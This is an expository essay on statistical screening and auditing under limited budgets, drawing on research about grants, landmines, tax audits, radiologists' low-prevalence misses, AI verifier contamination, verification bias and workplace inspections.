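A government with a limited number of grants faces another version of the problem. It can audit some applicants to confirm that they are in need, but it can also give grants without an audit. In *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation*, Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2026) prove that the best policy is to give grants directly to the people most likely to be in need and audit those just below them. (They call the audit "screening.") Anyone an audit confirms to be in need also gets a grant.

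Suppose 1,000 people have probabilities of need spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and there are 350 grants. Applying the paper's formula for this case gives:

| Audits | Grants without an audit | Range of probabilities audited | People in need who get a grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350, above 65% | none | 288.8 |
| 100 | 283, above 72% | 62% to 72% | 309.9 |
| 200 | 212, above 79% | 59% to 79% | 327.4 |
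| 300 | 136, above 86% | 56% to 86% | 340.8 |

If the government audited the 100 people with the highest probabilities of being in need, as an inspector looking for positives would, about 95 of them would be in need and would have received grants anyway. The audits would free only about five grants and help about three more people in need, compared with 21 under the best policy.

The first audit goes to somebody at the cut-off, who has a 65% chance of being in need. If this person isn't in need, which has a 35% chance, the grant goes to somebody else with about a 65% chance of being in need. The audit therefore helps 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23, more people in need on average. Later audits add less, because they go to people whose status the government is surer about or who are less likely to be in need. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues prove that the value of an extra audit falls in this way for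 any distribution of probabilities.

If audits and grants come out of one purse, the upper limit of the audited range depends only on their relative cost. Auditing somebody with a probability q of being in need saves a wasted grant with probability 1 − q. This is worth doing if q is below

1 − (cost of an audit)/(cost of a grant).

If an audit costs a fifth as much as a grant, the government should give grants directly to everyone who is more than 80% likely to need one. If it costs as much as a grant, the government shouldn't audit anybody. The cutoff for direct grants is the same as the upper limit in the manufacturer's rule, because giving an unneeded grant corresponds to accepting a bad item. The lower limit depends on the size of the budget. If the money runs out before everyone above 80% has a grant, the best policy is to audit nobody.

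Cortes-Gomez and colleagues tested the policy on landmine data from Granada, a Colombian municipality divided into 773 squares of land, about 10% of which were contaminated. They assumed that teams could first survey 10% of the squares and then clear 10%. With no surveys, 37% of the cleared squares were contaminated. Surveying the squares just below the original cut-off raised this to 57%, and surveying the best range raised it to 70%. In a separate comparison with a simpler risk model, random surveys raised it only from 35% to 39%. The risk estimates came from a model trained on other municipalities, so the policy can work with imperfect probabilities, although a single municipality is a small test.

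### Looking for where the evidence is

In the examples so far, screening an item uses less of the budget than auditing it. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) considers a case in which the two use the same amount. Researchers ask people which of two AI models gives the better answer, and want to detect a difference with a limited number of judgements. The models may differ clearly on some types of question and hardly at all on others. The evidence in a judgement grows with the square of the preference rate's distance from 50%, so a judgement gives about four times as much evidence on a type where people prefer one model 70% of the time as on a type where they prefer it 60% of the time.

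The researchers can divide the judgements among types in proportion to how common each type is, or they can make a few judgements on every type and use the rest on the types with the largest differences. Lee proves that the second method can do better when a few types hold most of the evidence. When the evidence is spread evenly, no method does substantially better than proportional allocation, and the first round of a two-stage search is wasted.

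The first round can also use up much of the budget. Lee recommends at least 10 ln(m) judgements per type when there are m types. For 20 types, this is about 30 each, or 600 in all. A budget of 1,000 then leaves only 400. If we ignore the evidence from the first 600, the chosen types must give about 2.5 times as much evidence per judgement as the average type to make up for the judgements already used. With a budget of 3,000, they need to give only 1.25 times as much. In the two collections of chatbot comparisons that Lee studied, the evidence was mostly spread out across types.

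By the break-even rule, a screen that uses as much of the budget as an audit can't raise the yield. It can here because a judgement about one question also gives information about other questions of the same type, whereas the inspector's screening result applies only to the item screened.

### Buying the score selectively

The inspector has paid to score every item, but even a cheap score may not be worth buying for all of them. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the score optional. Its procedure is designed to decide between two possible values for the share of positives in a population at the lowest cost, while limiting the chance of error. For each item, the procedure can buy an AI judgement, a human judgement, or an AI judgement with the option of adding a human one afterwards. It stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

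In the simulations, 10% or 20% of items were positive, and the AI judged 80% of positives and 80% of negatives correctly. Obtaining an item cost 1 unit, and so did each AI judgement. When a human judgement cost 10 units, the combined procedure cost 1,093 units on average, 36% less than the 1,718 units for human judgements alone. AI judgements alone cost 2,021. The saving was about 20% when human judgements cost 5 or 20 units. It disappeared at 2 units, where people might as well judge everything, and at 50, where relying on the AI is cheaper.

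For the inspector, by contrast, the advantage of screening over random audits keeps growing as audits become more expensive. She needs an audit to confirm each hit, however many scores she has. Someone who only wants to know the share of positives can replace audits with many cheap judgements if the error rates of those judgements are known. If they aren't, Ham and colleagues first pay for a trial in which the AI and a person judge the same items.

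Human judgements still go mainly to items the AI labels positive. In the simulated example, checking one of these items gives more than five times as much evidence about the share of positives as checking an item the AI labels negative.

An inspector looking for positives can also choose which items to screen. If an audit costs 100c and a hit is worth 1,070c, she should audit only items with at least a 9% probability of being positive. In a source where 0.1% of items are positive, only about 1% of the positives would score high enough to reach that threshold. Screening an item from that source is therefore worth about 0.003c, which is less than the c it costs. If an item is already 90% likely to be positive, a score would lead her to skip the audit only about once in 700 times, so she should audit the item without screening it.

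## Audits that make mistakes

So far we have assumed that audits are always right, but real auditors make errors. A tax examiner can mistake a lawful deduction for evasion, and a radiologist can miss a tumour. The inspector therefore needs to know how many of the items she confirms as positive are truly positive.

Suppose her audit confirms 90% of the positives it covers and wrongly confirms 2% of the negatives. A confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 90/2, or 45. If she audits items at random at 1% prevalence, a confirmation raises the odds that an item is positive from 1:99 to 45:99, so only 31% of the items she confirms are positive. Although the audit is fairly accurate, negatives are so common that wrong confirmations outnumber right ones by more than two to one.

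### Why screening makes a fallible audit more trustworthy

If she audits only items flagged by the filter with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, the odds that an item is positive start at 16:99. A confirmation raises them to 720:99, so 88% of confirmed items are positive. The audit still wrongly confirms 2% of the negatives it covers, but it covers only about six negatives for each positive instead of 99.

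Negative audit results are less reliable in an enriched queue because it contains more positives for the inspector to miss. An item with a negative audit result has a 1.6% chance of actually being positive if the screen flagged it, compared with 0.1% if the inspector picked it at random. She misses about 1.4 positives in every 100 audits of flagged items.

### When the screen and the audit make the same mistakes

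Multiplying the two likelihood ratios, 16 and 45, is correct only if the screen and the audit err independently given the truth. This condition is called *conditional independence*. Among negatives, those with a flag must be no more likely than the others to fool the audit, and among positives, those with a flag must be no easier to confirm. (Flags and confirmations still tend to occur together in the pool as a whole, because both are more common among positives.)

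The condition fails if the same features mislead both stages. An honest business with unusual accounts, for example, may look fraudulent to both a computer and an examiner. The audit would wrongly confirm 198 of the 9,900 negatives in the pool, and in the extreme case all 198 are among the 495 negatives that the filter flags. The table shows what happens if the inspector audits every item in each group.

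| Items audited | Positives confirmed | Negatives confirmed | Share of confirmed items that are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Flagged items, independent errors | 72 | 10 | 88% |
| Flagged items, shared errors | 72 | 198 | 27% |

With shared errors, a confirmed item is slightly less likely to be positive than one confirmed in a random audit, because the flag misses some positives but excludes none of the negatives that the audit would wrongly confirm. Flagging still saves work, since the inspector finds 72 positives with 575 audits, but she can't tell them from the 198 negatives confirmed by mistake. A smaller overlap also lowers the share of confirmed items that are positive, to 59% if a quarter of the audit's potential mistakes are flagged.

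She can always multiply the flag's likelihood ratio by that of a confirmation *among flagged items*. With shared errors, the audit confirms 40% of flagged negatives, so the second ratio is 90/40, or 2.25, rather than 45. Testing the audit on randomly chosen negatives would not reveal this, because it wrongly confirms only 2% of them. To measure the rate among flagged negatives, she has to check some flagged items with a more accurate method than her usual audit.

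Having the same person repeat an audit may help a great deal in one task and much less in another, depending on how often they miss the same things again. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports an experiment in which people searched the same displays twice. In one condition, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of displays, compared with the 6.8% expected if misses were independent. But *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) describes an earlier study in which people searched for a letter T among Ls, and missing a target once hardly changed the chance of missing it again.

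*VSTRESS* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) simulated a majority vote among five automatic checks. The vote raised balanced accuracy by 11 percentage points when the checks erred independently, but the gain shrank to zero as their errors became fully shared.

### Why people miss rare targets

A human auditor's error rates can also change with prevalence. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Psychologists call this increase in misses the *low-prevalence effect*. False alarms were rarer at low prevalence. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) reports that the experiment used a few hundred images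 at high prevalence and 2,000 at low prevalence, which it gives as 2% rather than 1%.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening workload over nine months. Fourteen radiologists took part. The added mammograms raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a session of about three hours.

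| | Hospital workload, about 1% prevalence | Test session, 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms among normal mammograms | 20% | 27% |

All six radiologists in the test session found seven of the 15 cancers that their group had missed in the hospital, so those seven were visible. One weakness of the comparison is that the radiologists knew the second session was a test. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real, which would have made the difference between the sessions smaller. But people may search more thoroughly in a test because they know somebody will mark their answers.

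Wolfe reports similar effects among specialists who examine cervical cells and among newly trained airport screeners. *Hip fracture or not?*, a study of medical practitioners, found that experts were also less willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, but novices became more willing.

A change in people's willingness to say "yes" explains most of the laboratory results. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The effect did not reliably differ between professionals and novices. The average shift in the evidence people demanded was 1.8 standard deviations. This is probably an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to report larger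 shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

Inattention may also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 members of the public searching at 10% and 50% prevalence, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

### Does an enriched queue improve the auditor?

If rarity makes auditors miss positives, a screen that makes positives more common should increase both the number they see and the share of those they recognize. Of the 80 flagged positives in the usual pool, an auditor would confirm 56 at the hospital's miss rate and 70 at the rate from the test session.

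The true gain is probably smaller, because the screen raises prevalence to 14%, not 50%, and Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in willingness grows with the difference in prevalence. The auditor would also raise more false alarms. In the study by Evans and colleagues, the likelihood ratio of a reported cancer was 70/20, or 3.5, in the hospital and 88/27, or 3.3, in the test session. A report was about equally good evidence in both settings, so the benefit came from finding more cancers.

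Auditors also have to notice that the queue has changed. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* found that experts and novices looking for abnormal blood cells adjusted to prevalence only when they received feedback on their answers. Caruso and colleagues also found larger shifts with feedback after every answer. An auditor who seldom learns whether she was right may therefore gain little from an enriched queue, but the original low prevalence may also have hurt her performance less.

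Telling auditors to expect more positive cases makes them look longer. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* reanalyses two studies by Reed and colleagues in which 22 experienced radiologists read sets of 30 chest X-rays. Half the images in each set were abnormal, but the researchers told the radiologists to expect 9, 15 or 22 abnormal ones. The radiologists spent an average of 8–10 seconds on a normal image when told to expect 9 abnormal ones, and 17–18 seconds when told to expect 22. However, earlier chest X-ray studies of this kind found no difference in accuracy, according to a conference abstract in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*.

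These possible gains come with the risk that auditors will defer to the flag. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. But auditors don't always defer. Radiologists in the MASAI trial dismissed most of the women whom the system had placed in its highest risk group.

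Even occasional deference to the screen harms the audit because the auditor repeats some of the screen's errors. Suppose she accepts the flag automatically in one case out of ten and otherwise judges independently. She then confirms nearly 12% of flagged negatives instead of 2%, and the share of confirmed items that are positive falls from 88% to 55%. She would barely notice a change in the positives, since she confirms 91% of them instead of 90%.

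An office can prevent this by hiding the flags and mixing flagged items with random ones, as the DWP does when it tests its fraud model. Auditors can still learn that positives are fairly common in their queue without knowing which items were flagged. Another option is to begin with a short burst of practice in which targets are common and every answer gets feedback. In laboratory work on baggage screening that Wolfe describes, people who did this missed fewer targets when targets became rare again.

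### A better second test can lower quality

Adding a second stage can make selection worse, even if every test errs independently and no tester defers to another. *Dynamic screening* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2022) gives the example of a government that has preventive treatment for 5% of a population and wants to give it to the people at highest risk of an infection. Risk is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A first test measures it with an error spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25.

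With one test, the government treats the 5% of people with the highest scores. With two, it gives the top 10% a second test, whose error lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and treats the half who score highest on it. Lagziel and Lehrer show that the average risk of the people treated is lower with two tests, even though the second test is more accurate than the first. The averages work out to about 0.925 with one test and 0.922 with two, compared with 0.975 for a perfect test.

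The first test has to let through twice as many people when a second one follows. Under the one-test policy, nobody with a risk below 0.78 can get treatment, but the shortlist for the second test includes people with risks as low as 0.68. The second test can't sort the people on this shortlist well, because its errors span 0.4 while their risks span only 0.32. In this example, adding the second test helps only if its errors are no larger than about 0.18. A perfect second test would raise the average to 0.956.

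The loss also depends on the government's questionable rule of ignoring the first score once the shortlist is complete. Somebody who barely qualified then has the same chance as somebody with an outstanding result. If the government instead ranked the shortlist by the lowest risk consistent with both scores (the larger of the first score minus 0.25 and the second score minus 0.2), the average would rise to about 0.935, which is better than with one test. The second test provides useful information, and the harm comes from discarding the first result.

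In a 2021 version of the paper, Lagziel and Lehrer find the same problem with two equally accurate interviewers who must both approve a candidate. If a company hires 5% of applicants and both interviewers use the same cut-off, the average suitability of those hired is about 0.916, compared with 0.925 for a single interviewer. To hire 5% of applicants, each of the two has to be more lenient than a single interviewer would be.

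Lagziel and Lehrer prove that one stage beats two when the final selection is strict enough, provided that errors stay within fixed limits and each stage rejects at least a set share of candidates. Two stages do better when most candidates succeed, and a long series of lenient stages approaches perfect selection even if every stage has the same error. These results apply to a fixed number of places, whereas an inspector who may confirm as many or as few items as her audits support doesn't have to relax her standard of proof to fill a quota.

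### When mistakes feed later work

A wrong confirmation does more harm if later work builds on it. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses an AI system that generates candidates, such as proofs or molecules, and submits them to a verifier. The system adds the accepted candidates to its store of knowledge, trains on that store and generates more.

Let M be the share of generated candidates that are valid and new, and U the share that are invalid. The remaining candidates repeat earlier discoveries. If the verifier accepts a share r of valid candidates and a share δ of invalid ones, and few new discoveries appear twice in the same round, then

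invalid share of new acceptances ≈ δU / (rM + δU).

This is Bayes' rule again, but M shrinks as the system uses up the easy discoveries. The table assumes that half of all candidates are invalid and that the verifier accepts 90% of valid candidates and 1% of invalid ones.

| New valid candidates (M) | Invalid share of new acceptances | False-positive rate needed to keep that share at 10% |
|---|---|---|
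| 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 1% | 36% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 85% | 0.02% |

As new discoveries become harder to find, a verifier that was good enough at the start becomes inadequate, even if it gets no worse. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap.

Training can then multiply the mistakes. In the paper's model, each round of training raises the probability of generating candidates that resemble those in the store. If a round doubles the odds of a falsely accepted candidate relative to a valid one that the system hasn't yet found, ten rounds raise them about a thousandfold. Pulling the system back towards a fixed starting distribution each round limits this growth. If the pull is half as strong as the tendency to stay with the current distribution, training that would otherwise double the odds each round raises them at most fourfold in total. But the false result remains in the store,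 and the system keeps training on it.

The model assumes that verification decisions are independent across candidates, and Avestimehr and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't capture correlated errors. Such errors can make it less useful to check accepted results again before using them. In the last row of the table, a second check with the same error rates but independent mistakes would cut the invalid share from 85% to about 6%. If the second check made exactly the same mistakes as the first, the share would stay at 85%.

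## Random audits: what they measure and whom they deter

An inspector who audits only flagged items learns how often a flag is right, but not how many positives the screen misses. Suppose she audits all 575 flagged items in a pool of 10,000 and finds 80 positives, a hit rate of 14%. If the 9,425 unflagged items contain 20 more, the prevalence is 1% and the flag has a lift of 14. If they contain about 1,310 more, positives are as common among unflagged items as among flagged ones, and the flag is worthless. Her hit rate is 14% in both cases, so she can tell them apart only by auditing some unflagged items, most of which will turn out to be negative.

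### Verification bias

Suppose she also audits 300 unflagged items, chosen at random. On average, these include 0.64 positives. If she calculates the screen's error rates from the audited items alone, she gets the middle column of this table:

| | Audited items only | After weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged positives | 80 | 80 |
| Unflagged positives | 0.64 | 20 |
| Flagged negatives | 495 | 495 |
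| Unflagged negatives | 299.36 | 9,405 |
| Sensitivity | 99% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 62% | 5% |

*Verification bias* arises when the result of a screen affects which items get the accurate check, as when doctors order biopsies mainly for patients with a positive first test. Here, it makes the screen wrongly appear to catch nearly every positive and to flag most negatives. In a review of earlier work, Ham and colleagues credit Begg and Greenes (1983) with showing that an analysis must take this selection into account.

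The correction is to weight each audited item by the inverse of its chance of selection. The inspector audits every flagged item, so each counts once. She audits 300 of the 9,425 unflagged items, so each of those stands for 31.4 items. In general,

estimated number of positives = sum of 1/πᵢ over the positives she finds,

where πᵢ is the chance that she audits item i. A positive enters the sum with probability πᵢ and then adds 1/πᵢ, so it adds 1 on average. The estimate is therefore right on average, whatever the quality of the screen.

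Her estimate of the screen's sensitivity can still be far off in any one year. If the screen misses 20 positives, her 300 random audits find none of them 52% of the time, and she then estimates the sensitivity at 100%. They find exactly one 34% of the time, and her estimate is then 72%.

The weights also have to reflect the true chances of selection. If the inspector picks 300 unflagged items that look odd to her and finds three positives among them, weighting by 31.4 gives an estimate of 94 missed positives instead of 20. No weight can correct for items she would never have audited.

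The idea of combining a cheap measurement of many items with an expensive one of a few predates this correction. Jerzy Neyman introduced *double sampling* in 1938 for surveys in which the quantity of interest is expensive to measure but a related one is cheap. The surveyor measures the cheap quantity in a large sample, groups people by it, and then measures the expensive one for some people in each group. Tenenbein (1970) studied yes-or-no properties, using a fallible classifier on the large sample and an exact one on part of it, and worked out the best sizes for the two samples given their costs.

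To estimate a total, the inspector should divide her audits among groups in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation of its outcomes. With 100 audits, she would check about 31 flagged items and 69 unflagged ones. Using the flag reduces the standard error of her estimate from about 99 positives to 63, but the true total is only 100, so she needs far more than 100 audits for a useful estimate.

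### What a clean audit can rule out

Suppose the inspector audits 20 unflagged items at random and finds no positives. This is weak evidence that the screen misses few positives, because if 13.9% of unflagged items were positive, 20 audits would still find none about 5% of the time. So at 95% confidence, she can conclude only that the screen missed no more than about 1,300 positives. By coincidence, 13.9% is also her hit rate among flagged items, so the 20 audits barely show that flagged items are more likely to be positive than unflagged ones.

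If n random audits are all clean, the largest number of missed positives that she can't rule out is

9,425 × (1 − 0.05^(1/n)),

which is close to 3 × 9,425/n when n is large. Adding the 80 positives she has found gives the lowest recall compatible with her results:

| Clean audits of unflagged items | Missed positives she can't rule out | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,311 | 6% |
| 100 | 278 | 22% |
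| 300 | 94 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 28 | 74% |

She also can't count on the 300 audits finding no positives. If they find one, the limit rises from 94 to about 150.

The limit applies to the share of unflagged items that are positive, so the number of possible misses grows with the pool. In a pool ten times as large, the limit after 300 clean audits would be about 940 missed positives. For the same reason, *More Claims, Less Evidence* concludes that the amount of checking an AI-generated text needs must grow roughly in proportion to its length when false claims are few.

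### Certifying what may be skipped

A random audit can also determine how much of a pool is safe to leave unchecked. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) applies this to electricity grids. Grid operators need to know whether the failure of any one line would overload another. They can simulate each failure in full, which is slow, or use a quick linear approximation that is sometimes wrong. They want to skip as many full simulations as possible without skipping many positives, which here are failures that would cause an overload.

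She first scores every failure with the approximation. Then she runs the full simulation on a random sample, which she chooses without looking at the scores. Starting with a low cut-off, she examines the sampled failures that score below it. If they show with 90% confidence that at most 15% of all failures below the cut-off are positive, she accepts it and tries a slightly higher one. She stops at the first cut-off that doesn't pass and simulates everything above the last one that did. (If she tried every cut-off and kept the highest that passed, a bad one would get through by luck too often.)

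With no positives in the sample, the number of sampled failures she needs below a cut-off is

ln(0.1)/ln(1 − α),

where α is the share of positives she will tolerate. That comes to 15 for a tolerance of 15%, 45 for 5% and 230 for 1%. Manoharan's full method needs somewhat more, because it also uses the results to choose the size of the sample.

Manoharan tested the method on three simulated grids. On the largest, with 1,354 nodes, a change in how the grid was run made the approximation so unreliable that about a third of the failures it cleared would have caused an overload. Adding a 10% safety margin didn't help, because the approximation predicted no overload for most of the dangerous failures. With the random audit, only 1.1% of the skipped failures were dangerous, but the method ran 47% of the full simulations.

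The method doesn't need an accurate screen to be safe. If the approximation gets worse, the random sample contains more positives below each cut-off, and the operator has to simulate more failures. In a test on another grid with a new way of controlling the power plants, the saving shrank to about 16%. But a tolerance of 15% is loose for a safety check, and at 1% the method saved simulations only on the largest grid. The guarantee covers only the share of skipped failures that are dangerous, not the damage any one of them could do.

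### Screens that learn from their own choices

Many offices retrain their screens on the results of past audits. If they audit only what the screen selects, a blind spot can last indefinitely. Suppose the 20 positives that the inspector's screen misses are all tax returns from a new kind of business. She audits the flagged returns, finds 80 positives of the familiar kinds and trains a new screen on them. The new screen has no examples of the fraud that the old one missed, so it will probably miss that fraud too. Meanwhile, its hit rate may rise each year as it gets better at recognising the familiar kinds. This is called the *selective labels* problem, because the inspector learns the truth only about selected items.

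Random audits of unflagged returns can break the cycle, but slowly. With 300 a year, she has a 48% chance of finding at least one missed positive in the first year and, if each year's pool is similar, a 96% chance within five years. One example is too few to train a screen on, though she may learn from it where to look for others.

According to Henderson and colleagues, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) avoids the problem by training one of its main risk scores only on its random research audits. But random audits burden many people who have paid what they owe, and critics want fewer such audits.

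Henderson and colleagues tested whether the agency could combine the two kinds of audit. They treated the taxpayers in the research audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population. Each method of selecting returns could pick 600 a year from more than 10,000, and was given the results after a delay. All methods picked at random for the first two years. Because this was a simulation on past data, taxpayers couldn't react to the new methods.

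| How the method chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Audits finding less than $200 | Bias in estimated average | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 53% | 1.5% | 15% |
| Largest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 37% | 16% | 9% |
| Largest predicted amounts, plus 10% at random | $41.3 million | 38% | 6% | 8% |
| Lottery weighted by predicted amount | $41.5 million | 38% | 0.4% | 31% |

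The weighted lottery groups returns by predicted amount and draws more often from the groups with larger amounts. Because every return has a known chance of selection, analysts can weight each audited return by the inverse of that chance and estimate the average unpaid tax without relying on the model. The lottery costs little revenue. It brings in $2.1 million less than choosing the returns with the largest predicted amounts, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

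The lottery's estimate is much noisier, because a few returns with a low chance of selection carry very large weights. The typical error, combining bias and random variation, is about 31% for the lottery, 19% for choosing the largest amounts and 10% for choosing them with some random audits. In a single year, the last method would usually come closest to the truth. Henderson and colleagues still consider its bias undesirable for public policy, because it comes with no guarantee. A persistent bias also doesn't average out over the years the way random variation does.

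The measured benefit of targeting also depends heavily on the measure used. Auditing the cases with the largest predicted amounts found more than three times as much money as random audits. But random audits found at least $200 in 47% of cases, so the lift in the number of hits was only about 1.35.

### When people know the filter

Unlike molecules in a chemical screen, taxpayers may change their behavior when a scoring rule is published. If a tax office audits every return with a score above 0.8 and none below, a taxpayer who knows the formula can adjust her return until it scores 0.79. Evaders then cluster just below the cut-off and escape audit. The hit rate above the cut-off may stay high for a while because some evaders don't know the rule.

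To deter evasion, the office has to make it a bad bet. Suppose a taxpayer hides an amount of tax E. If the office audits her, she must pay E plus a penalty of πE, and otherwise she keeps E. With an audit probability of a, she gains nothing on average if a(1 + π)E is at least E, or

a ≥ 1/(1 + π).

Kumacheva's *Tax Auditing Using Statistical Information about Taxpayers* uses this condition to calculate how much auditing different penalties require. If the penalty equals the hidden tax, the office must audit half of the taxpayers who might be evading. If the penalty is five times the hidden tax, auditing 17% is enough. An office that audits 1% at random would need a penalty of 99 times the hidden tax. The calculation assumes that every audit detects evasion and that people care only about their average gain. People who dread audits or prefer to be honest need less deterrence.

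An office that can't commit itself to a policy faces another difficulty. Suppose an audit costs £1,000, each evader hides £5,000 of tax, and the penalty is another £5,000. If nobody evades, audits lose money and the office will want to stop them. Once it stops, everybody will want to evade, and audits become profitable again. The only stable outcome is a *mixed strategy*, in which both sides act unpredictably. The office audits half of the taxpayers at random, and one in ten taxpayers evades. An evader then expects to pay £5,000, which is the amount she hoped to save. An audit brings in £1,000 on average, which covers its cost.

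The hit rate in this example is 10%, and it depends only on the cost of an audit and the amount recovered from an evader. If the office could commit to auditing 51% of taxpayers, nobody would gain by evading, and the hit rate could fall to zero because the audits were deterring all evasion. In *Audits as Signals*, Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2013) study taxpayers who are unsure how good an office is at auditing. They find that a weak office can sometimes induce compliance by imitating a strong one, and that hit rates may be no guide to the quality of an office's work.

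Economic theorists have often recommended a cut-off in reported income. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (1997), in *Optimal Auditing with Heterogeneous Income*, find that for each source of income the best policy is to audit only people who report less than a certain amount. If the cut-off is £40,000, someone who earns £100,000 can safely report £40,000. The people with the highest incomes then hide the most, which makes the tax system regressive.

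A screen can change this. In *Auditing with Signals*, Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2002) give the office a free signal correlated with true income, such as the value of a taxpayer's house, and let it commit to a policy in advance. Their main result is that the bias in favour of high earners may become a bias against them. This makes sense if the office expects higher reports from people who appear rich, because a report of £40,000 is then no longer safe for somebody with an expensive house.

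But a signal deters people only if they can't tell whether there is one against them. Suppose the penalty equals the hidden tax, so that the office needs an average audit rate of 50%. A fifth of the people who report a certain income have a warning signal against them, and the office audits them twice as often as the rest. Kumacheva's formula then gives audit rates of 83% for those with a signal and 42% for those without. The average is 50%, but a taxpayer who knows she has no signal against her faces only 42% and can gain by evading. This is a reason for secrecy. Arias (2005) points out that the models assume taxpayers know the audit rules, while real tax administrations keep them confidential.

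Enlarging the pool can also weaken deterrence. If the inspector screens 10,000 people instead of 1,000 with the same 100 audits, her hit rate may rise, but the average chance of an audit falls from 10% to 1%. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models this for scientific papers. Reviewers verify some papers properly and judge the rest by signs that are easy to check. Authors divide their effort between being right and improving those signs. As reviewers verify a smaller share of papers, authors gain more from improving the signs, and below a certain share they do best by putting no effort into being right. The model assumes that a polished paper is no more likely than any other to be verified. If reviewers verified the most impressive papers first, polishing a paper would also raise its chance of being verified.

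### Checking a few self-graded exams

Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, design a rule under which better claims are checked more often. Students take an exam at home and report their own scores. The teacher can call some students in to verify their scores, and gives zero to anyone caught lying.

She sets a floor, say 60%. Anyone who reports 60% or less gets 60% without a check. She checks a higher report t with probability

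(t − 0.6)/t,

which is 25% for a report of 80% and 40% for a report of 100%. A student who lies and reports t gets t if she escapes a check, so her expected grade is t × 0.6/t, or 60%. The size of the lie makes no difference. An honest student gets her true score or 60%, whichever is higher, so lying never pays, even for a student who knows the whole rule.

The drawback is that weak students get better grades than they deserve. If true scores are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the teacher checks about 19% of the class and raises the average grade by one percentage point. A higher floor would reduce checks but inflate grades more. Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule with the same maximum penalty can reduce both checks and grade inflation, as long as it never punishes honest students and makes honesty the best policy.

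The same paper also applies the rule to US income tax in 2013, replacing the grade with the share of income a taxpayer keeps. Auditing 30% of people would be enough to make everyone report truthfully with no loss of tax. If the government capped the top tax rate at 25%, it would need to audit only 14.6%. These figures are calculated from the distribution of incomes and assume that audits are perfect and that the penalty takes a cheat's entire income. The IRS could afford to audit only a far smaller share of people, which shows how hard it is to remove every incentive to lie.

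### Border inspections and workplace safety

The US government runs both targeted and random inspections for agricultural pests at its borders. One programme inspects the cargo and luggage that seem most likely to carry pests. A second, monitoring programme inspects random samples to estimate how often pests arrive. Officials can compare this estimate with the number of pests that the targeted inspections intercept. For example, if officials estimated from the random sample that 1,000 infested containers arrived in a year, and targeted inspections caught 300, the recall of the targeted inspections would be 30%.

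*Optimal Sampling Strategy for Probability Estimation* (Ma, Leibowicz and Hasenbein) describes two decisions that relied on the monitoring data. After an outbreak of African swine fever in the Caribbean, officials changed how often they inspected passengers before departure. They also rejected a plan to clear passengers in advance in a Southeast Asian country because the random samples showed a significant risk.

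The samples could be more informative for the same effort. Inspectors open several boxes in each container they sample, and boxes in the same container tend to be alike. If every container were either entirely infested or entirely clean, opening ten boxes in it would reveal no more than opening one. In a numerical study based on the port of Long Beach, Ma and colleagues find that inspectors would usually get better estimates by sampling more containers and opening fewer boxes in each.

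The best field evidence on the value of inspections comes from workplace inspections by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Each year OSHA listed about 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates, and a further 7,000 with the next highest. Most local offices couldn't inspect a whole list, so a computer program chose workplaces from it at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used this lottery to estimate that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%.

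That result comes from random assignment. Johnson and colleagues then used past data to simulate other ways of choosing workplaces to inspect. OSHA had relied on injury rates from two years earlier, and a workplace with a bad record may have been unlucky or may have improved since. In the simulations, OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a machine-learning model predicted the largest reduction. Inspecting those with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) puts the potential gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade, worth nearly $1 billion.

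Without the lottery, they could have predicted which workplaces would have many injuries, but would have had much weaker evidence about which ones an inspection would make safer. Their results apply to the kinds of workplace on OSHA's lists, where injury rates were several times the national average.

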